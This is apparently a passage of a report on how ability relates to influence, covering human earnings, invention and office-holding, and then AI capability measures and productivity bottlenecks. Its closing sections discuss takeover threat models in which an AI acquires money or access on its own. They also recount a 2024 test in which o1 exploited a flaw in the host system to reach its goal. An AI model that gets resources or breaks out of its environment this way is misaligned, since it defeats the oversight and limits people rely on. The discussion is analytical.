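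The studies disagree much more about the slope at the top than about how top earners score on average. In all three countries, the top 1 percent of earners scored roughly one standard deviation above the middle. In Finland their average score was at the 80th percentile, so about one man in five scored higher than the average top earner. *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, links the Nordic result to the claim that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. An average at the 80th percentile is well short of extremely smart, though the very top performers may be a far smaller group than the top 1 percent of earners.

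Pay also reflects bargaining power and the state of an industry. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in Swedish finance had surged over several decades but found no evidence that the industry's workers had become more talented. Pay can also fail to reflect enormous effects. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, which anyone can use without paying him a royalty.

### Patents and publications

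Patents and scientific papers are closer measures of impact, because other people can build on them. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest scores on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median. But a patent shows only that an idea was new and that someone thought it worth protecting, and many patented inventions never reach a customer.

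The best-known evidence on exceptional ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. To find gifted children, researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college admissions test meant for students about four years older. In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1 percent in mathematical reasoning. By about age 50, they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. About 4 percent had tenure at a major research university, far more than in the general population.

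Even within the top 1 percent of ability, participants who scored in the top quarter at age 13 were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, publish research and obtain patents. This is evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops helping once a person is clever enough.

These results don't isolate the effect of ability. Families who enter a child in a talent search may also provide books, good schools and encouragement, and the program itself may have given participants opportunities. The outcomes measured also favor academic careers, since publishing is part of a professor's job. A participant who ran an excellent hospital might have no papers or patents.

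### Political office

Public office is a measure of power, since politicians make decisions for many other people. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) collected records on about 50,000 people who won seats on Swedish municipal councils or in parliament between 1982 and 2010. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had scores from conscription tests of IQ and leadership potential. Politicians did better than the population on both tests. Scores rose with each step from unsuccessful candidates to councilors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite professions.

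Ability itself seems to help people win office in Sweden. Rich families could produce the same pattern by raising children who do well on tests and also getting them into office, but the politicians outscored their own siblings, and their parents' incomes and social class closely matched those of the whole population. The pattern may not hold in countries where campaigns cost more.

However, the ranking by ability doesn't quite match the ranking by influence. Members of parliament scored highest, but Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Municipalities spend about a quarter of Sweden's GDP and run its schools, child care and elderly care.

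Holding office is also a poor measure of how much difference a person makes. Swedish parties rank the candidates on their ballots, and voters rarely change the order. If one councilor had never run, the next person on the party's list would often have cast the same votes. A politician with a lot of formal power may therefore have very little impact beyond what their replacement would have had.

### Talent and opportunity

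Swedish politicians come from all social classes, but in other fields people with equal talent get very unequal results. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. Each year's contestants attempt the same six problems, for a maximum of 42 points, so their scores can be compared fairly across countries.

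Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics publications later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. But contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from high-income countries. That gap in publications is about as large as the one associated with scoring 16 points lower.

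Citations measure influence on other researchers in a single field, so a contestant who gave up mathematics to become a doctor would count as having had no influence. Some of the gap may therefore come from talented people in poorer countries choosing other useful careers, but the gap still shows that the same ability can lead to quite different effects.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for about 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median incomes. In New York City, where school test scores were also available, third-grade math scores predicted who would later hold a patent, but they explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from high-income and lower-income families.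 Children from low-income families who scored in the top 5 percent were no more likely to become inventors than children from high-income families with below-average scores.

Exposure to inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Among people who now live in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent computer technology, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, are especially likely to patent those. A difference in general ability wouldn't explain why people invent in the same fields as the adults they grew up around.

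The correlation between ability and influence can therefore change. In New York, high scores mattered much more for children who also had opportunities, so giving more children those opportunities would probably strengthen the correlation.

### Why the extremes don't match

Even where ability clearly helps, the ablest people and the most influential people are mostly different people. Suppose that ability and influence both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of r. Measured in standard deviations from the average, a person's expected influence is

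$$\mathbb{E}[\text{influence} \mid \text{ability} = a] = r\,a$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between ability and influence, someone 3 standard deviations above average in ability is expected to be only 0.9 standard deviations above average in influence. About one person in 740 is that able, but nearly one in five has more influence than that. The chance that such an able person is also 3 standard deviations above average in influence is only about 1.4 percent, though this is ten times the chance for someone chosen at random.

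The formula also works in reverse. Someone 3 standard deviations above average in influence is expected to be 0.9 above average in ability. In a population of a million, we would expect more than 70,000 people to have greater ability than the most influential person. Influence also depends on ambition, health, connections and timing, and most of these have usually gone well at once for the person at the top. Moderately able people far outnumber brilliant ones, so the luckiest person will probably be moderately able.

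Swedish chief executives fit this pattern closely. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) covers 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median CEO of a company with at least $1.3 billion in assets was in the top 0.1 percent of the population for income but only the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. On a bell curve, these are about 3.1 and 0.95 standard deviations above average, as we would expect from a correlation of about 0.3.

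The best predictor of whether a man became a CEO was a psychologist's assessment of him at age 18, which covered qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. Cognitive ability came next, followed by height. In a weighted combination of all three, the median large-company CEO was in the top 5 percent. But for every large-company CEO, more than a hundred other men in management had a better combination than that median and did not run a large company during the years studied. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that these CEOs received.

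Influence probably doesn't follow a bell curve, however. A cook can feed only so many people in a day, but printers can make any number of copies of a textbook. If most teachers choose the best textbook, being slightly better than a rival can bring an author many times as many readers. Outcomes like this are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. (The author's effect on what students learn may be much smaller than the sales suggest, because without this book they would have used the second-best one.)

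One way to model heavy tails is to assume each standard deviation multiplies influence by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount. The table compares two factors, with the correlation between ability and the logarithm of influence held at 0.3.

| | Each standard deviation doubles influence | Each standard deviation multiplies influence by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all influence held by the most influential 1 percent | 5% | 49% |
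| Average influence of people 3 standard deviations up in ability, compared with people of average ability | 1.9 times | 7.9 times |
| Share of all influence held by everyone at least 3 standard deviations up in ability | 0.3% | 1% |
| Correlation between ability and the amount of influence | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With the heavier tail, very able people have nearly eight times as much influence on average, but less able people still hold 99 percent of the total. In the right-hand column, each extra standard deviation of ability doubles a person's average influence, yet the ordinary correlation (last row) is only 0.05 because a few values are enormous. A researcher who found such a small correlation might wrongly conclude that ability hardly matters.

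Luck can even make the people at the very top less able, on average, than those just below them. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. In a simpler, hypothetical example, a field has 10 brilliant people and 1,000 competent ones. Six of the brilliant people and 30 of the competent ones do well, so 17 percent of this group is brilliant. Two of those six and 20 of those 30 also get the lucky break needed to become stars. Only 9 percent of the stars are brilliant, even though a brilliant person in the field is ten times as likely as a competent one to become a star. This effect might explain the Swedish plateau, but we would still need to explain why luck didn't produce one in Finland or Norway.

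### Stalin and the physicists

Patel uses extreme cases to argue that people confuse intelligence with power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, he argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent. Patel suggests that extreme power might be less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and made it decisive. Donald Trump, by contrast, has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.

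The Stalin example is a weak objection to a definition of intelligence based on what someone could achieve with given means. Under that definition, we would have to compare Stalin with other people who had the same party, army and secret police, and there is little reason to think he would come first.

Even with a correlation of 0.3, the most powerful people would rarely be the most intelligent, so Patel's further observation that physicists are not running the world can't show that the link is weaker than that. Many physicists have also never tried to gain power. In Sweden, cognitive ability predicted who became a CEO better than height did, though running a company is very different from running a superpower.

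Some readers replied that intelligence can still matter even if power also depends on charisma, ambition and a taste for risk. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Nordic data support this reply. Bratsberg and colleagues found that some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores. If intelligence were irrelevant, low scorers would be as common among top earners as among everyone else. Adams and colleagues similarly conclude that the traits they measured seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

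Another reader of Patel's essay argued that human power depends on combining different people's abilities. A brilliant physicist may understand little about how society works, and a president may not know what physicists could do with a government's resources. If so, combining intelligence with authority could have effects that neither would have alone, as when a president has a good scientific adviser.

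### Individuals and nations

Patel thinks intelligence may do more for groups than for individuals, and he bases a forecast about automated firms on this view. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel argues that Britain's many people like Trevithick helped it build a global empire. Trevithick lacked wealth and power, but his intelligence still had an impact, since other engineers used high-pressure steam to drive locomotives and factories.

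Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones for the general claim. Jones argues that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with its prosperity. He attributes this difference to *spillovers*, the benefits of intelligence for other people. He argues that more intelligent populations save more, cooperate more and vote for better economic policies. They can also manage fragile kinds of production, such as making computer chips, in which one person's mistake can ruin everyone else's work.

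A stronger correlation across countries than across individuals doesn't by itself show that there are spillovers. Suppose the correlation between ability and income is 0.3 for individuals, and nobody's ability affects anyone else's income. If people are then sorted into groups of 1,000 whose average abilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, individual luck largely cancels out within each group. The correlation between average ability and average income rises to about 0.95, even though an extra point of ability still adds the same amount to income.

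Jones therefore needs to show that a point of IQ is worth more to a country than to a person. He estimates that one extra point goes with roughly 1 percent higher wages for an individual and roughly 6 percent higher income per person for a country. Spillovers would explain the difference, but so would anything that raises both test scores and incomes, such as better schools, better nutrition or less disease. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century. That is far too fast for genetic change, which suggests that living conditions have a large effect on scores.

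The national IQ figures are also unreliable. Much of this research uses data that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with several coauthors. The demographer Rebecca Sear has pointed out that the figure for Angola came from 19 people, and the one for Eritrea from children in orphanages. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2010) reviewed studies of sub-Saharan Africa and estimated an average IQ of about 82, while Lynn had put it below 70. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries. The worst data tend to come from the poorest countries, so the errors may not cancel out. Scores that are too low in those countries would exaggerate the link between IQ and income.

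International school tests offer better evidence because they usually draw on large, representative samples of students. The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries with higher scores on these tests had faster economic growth. That fits the idea that skilled populations achieve more together. But the tests measure learning as well as intelligence, and a well-run government might improve both its schools and its economy.

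## Do more capable AI systems change the world in proportion?

Human ability changes slowly, so studies of its effects mostly compare different people. AI systems have improved so quickly that researchers can compare the same kind of work before and after better systems arrived. They need separate measures of capability and its effects.

### What an AI agent is in a position to change

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* treats intelligence and causal impact separately. It grades AI agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks an agent can handle) and *efficacy*, its term for causal impact. Efficacy depends on how much control an agent has within its environment and how much that environment matters to people. Some agents act only inside a simulation, some affect the world through people who follow their advice, and some act on physical things directly.

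An agent that can only observe gets an efficacy of 0 anywhere. One with minor control over a simulation gets 1, and each step up in control or in the type of environment adds a point, up to a maximum of 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade four systems:

| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 3 | 2 |
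| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 2 | 4 |

AlphaGo beat the best human players but gets the lowest efficacy rating, because it can only place stones in a game. The car handles a narrower range of tasks than either language model, but it can injure someone. An AI financial adviser that can place trades worth millions of dollars has more efficacy than one that can only recommend them, even if both run on the same model.

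These grades describe potential impact, so they are closer to what this report calls power. A Waymo car, for example, has a grade of 4 even when it is parked. The grades can also miss effects that people pass on. AlphaGo had a small influence on the world outside the simulation when professional Go players studied its games and changed their opening moves.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw a similar distinction between capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that humans became powerful by using tools, not through raw intelligence. On this basis, they expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools under human control. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor added that even a very capable system needs people and institutions to make certain choices before it has power in the real world.

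On this view, an invention such as the language model has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Companies turn it into products, some people adopt them early, and eventually organizations change how they work. Test scores measure only the invention. Narayanan points out in a set of slides that an AI system can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

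### How fast capability has risen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent *time horizon* as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the AI system takes. The standard method fits each system's results to a curve that we can write as

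$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a 32-hour task.

The best systems had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Progress has been more uneven on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new tests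 of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used a measure closer to ordinary work in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met this standard 2.5 percent of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

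The success rate is more than sixteen times as high, but this doesn't make the newer system sixteen times as capable. The failure rate is an equally valid comparison, and it fell by only about 40 percent, from 97.5 percent to 58.7 percent. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly but cannot show how much better one is than another.

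Time horizons have this problem too, even though they have a natural unit, the hour. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

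"In proportion" therefore has no single meaning when applied to general capability. Its meaning is clearer within one kind of work, where researchers can count the output of each stage.

### From code to software that people use

Software developers save each group of related changes to their code as a *commit*. They bundle commits into a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. Eventually they package the project as a *release* for users.

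Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each one adopted AI tools. They paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year might have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

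| Type of output | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Better tools had larger effects. Autocomplete alone raised the number of commits by about 40 percent. Adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding the second brought it to 180 percent. But releases rose by only 30 percent when commits rose by 180 percent.

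The effect seems to shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate overall increase in new apps since mid-2025 across four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the effort that people put in. If the amount arriving is multiplied by A, the stage's own output is multiplied by

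$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

θ is the percentage by which output would initially rise if 1 percent more arrived. σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that it replaces effort badly.

If θ is 0.5, doubling the code that arrives raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 percent, because somebody still has to review the code. If σ were 1 instead, doubling the code would raise output by 41 percent, and output would have no upper limit as the supply of code grew.

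This calculation assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. A team that saves time on writing code could spend it on reviewing, which would raise the ceiling. The study is also limited because developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the matching and a check on tools without AI reduce the risk that they were simply getting busier. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

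Companies that adopt AI coding tools appear to face the same bottleneck. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times, and compared changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at other firms. Coding productivity rose, but software output didn't rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code changes for revision.

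*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per person, the firm's own measure of output, did double. The firm did not later reverse a larger share of them, so the extra changes were apparently no more faulty than the earlier ones. This is compatible with the GitHub results, in which pull requests more than doubled but releases rose by only 30 percent. The order itself may have contributed to the increase, since developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

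### Why national statistics can't isolate AI

The whole economy shows no comparable jump. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

AI's effect on output per hour is the difference between the 2.1 percent rise and the rise that would have occurred in the same year without AI. Nobody can observe the second figure, so the 2.1 percent alone can't show whether AI's effect was large or small. Output per hour also depends on interest rates, trade, investment in other equipment and which businesses are growing. If it would have risen by 1 percent without AI, AI added 1.1 percentage points. If it would have risen by 3 percent, perhaps because firms would have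 spent less time learning new tools, AI subtracted 0.9 points.

Even a large effect on some tasks can be hard to detect in national productivity figures. If AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30 percent, and those tasks make up 2 percent of all costs in the economy, the total saving is 0.6 percent. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which normally varies by more than that for other reasons.

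### A backlog of security flaws

Software security shows in more detail how a bottleneck works. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws that an attacker could use to break into a program. But finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect anyone. The people who maintain the program have to confirm that the flaw is real, remove it without breaking anything else, test the new version and release it. Users then have to install it.

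Anthropic keeps a public list of security flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that, by the security firm VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed 217 of the flaws on the list and had received reports of another 4,866. Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed, though maintainers may still fix many of the others.

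Suppose an AI system reports 100 real flaws a week to maintainers who can fix ten. A system that reports 200 is better at its task, but the maintainers will still fix ten, and the backlog will grow by 190 a week instead of 90. Doubling the number of maintainers would double the fixes without any improvement in the AI.

Microsoft, which has paid staff and can send updates directly to its customers' computers, has done much more with the same kind of help. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume.

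More intelligence could still help the overloaded maintainers if it went into choosing which flaws to fix or writing the repairs. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). A system that could predict which flaws attackers would use would let maintainers prevent many more break-ins with the same ten fixes a week. An AI system that wrote reliable repairs could also let maintainers make more than ten fixes a week, as long as they trusted it enough not to check every line.

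### Delay, limit or mismeasurement?

One explanation for the gap between capability and effects is that organizations need time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. A company that reviews AI-written code the same way it reviews human-written code may be making the same mistake as the early factory owners. MIT Sloan similarly reports from the GitHub study that the benefits of AI depend on whether it eases the later stages of work. If delay is the main explanation, the effects of AI should keep growing for years even if models stop improving.

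Another possibility is that some other input will always be scarce. People have only so many hours for using apps, however many exist. Clinical trials take time, and factories need materials. If such limits are the main explanation, effects should level off even after organizations have adapted, and better models should add less and less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) expects something similar in AI research. OpenAI's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the paper cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

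The gap could also come partly from bad measurement, on either side. Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI systems can do in messy, everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time. The horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long inside Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, which is impressive but well short of the projected 27-hour horizon.

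Studies can also underestimate effects. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20 percent slower. It began a new experiment that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this made the measured benefit too small, since the people who rely on AI most were probably missing. The researchers also had trouble measuring how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

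Mismeasurement probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Demirer and colleagues didn't use benchmarks, and they found that effects shrank from one stage to the next among the same developers. Chen and Stratton found that reviews slowed, as a real bottleneck would cause them to. Neither study can show how long the bottleneck will last, because coding agents have been in wide use only since 2025.

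AI companies are a useful comparison because they control many of their own bottlenecks and know the tools well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), report its main estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration coming from AI. They calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely, because the published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. The estimated speedup is still far larger than any effect visible in national statistics, but far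 smaller than the growth in time horizons.

### Could a capable enough system get what it lacks?

All three explanations treat reviewers, money, equipment and permission as things an AI system either has or doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and to steer it toward chosen outcomes. They argue that a system good enough at both could find ways to get the resources it lacked. It could earn or steal money online, then persuade or pay people to do physical work.

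One example is a security test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The model was supposed to break into a server and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. The model found an opening in the system that hosted the test and used it to start the server with an added command that revealed the text.

The model used an opening that the testers had left by mistake, so the example doesn't show that a clever system can always create its own means. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the world is full of such mistakes and that a more capable system will find more of them. The backlog of security flaws supports that reply.

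Yudkowsky and Soares's view predicts a threshold instead of proportional growth. As long as an AI system depends on people for one essential step, improving the other steps adds little. Once it can perform every step or arrange for it to be done, its effects could grow suddenly. The GitHub model also has a threshold, because its ceiling disappears if no stage needs human effort. Small effects today are weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky and Soares, because both their view and the other explanations predict them. A better early sign would be AI systems acquiring money, computing power or access that nobody meant to give them, and acquiring more as they become more capable.

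Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to prevent this. They reject the idea of AI "as an agent in determining its future", in a passage that oliviahelens quotes in a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They think people can withhold power from capable systems through measures such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on access. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI systems clearly surpassed people at both, this part of the case for normal technology would fail, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends most on AI's skill at predicting and steering people.

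Patel, who thinks people gain power mainly through the cooperation of others, expects AI to gain it through automated firms. His essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) argues that the greatest advantage of AI workers will be that companies can copy them. A human firm can't hire a thousand copies of its best engineer, and it loses much of what she knows when she leaves. An automated firm could make as many copies of its best worker as it could buy computing power for, and every copy would start with the same knowledge.

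If Patel is right, the effects of AI will depend heavily on the number of copies and how well they work together, so those effects could grow greatly without any single system becoming more intelligent. The firms' owners would supply the money, contracts and legal standing that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to acquire for itself. We would first see companies with very few employees taking customers from larger rivals. Their power would be visible in their accounts long before any AI system had to outwit anyone.
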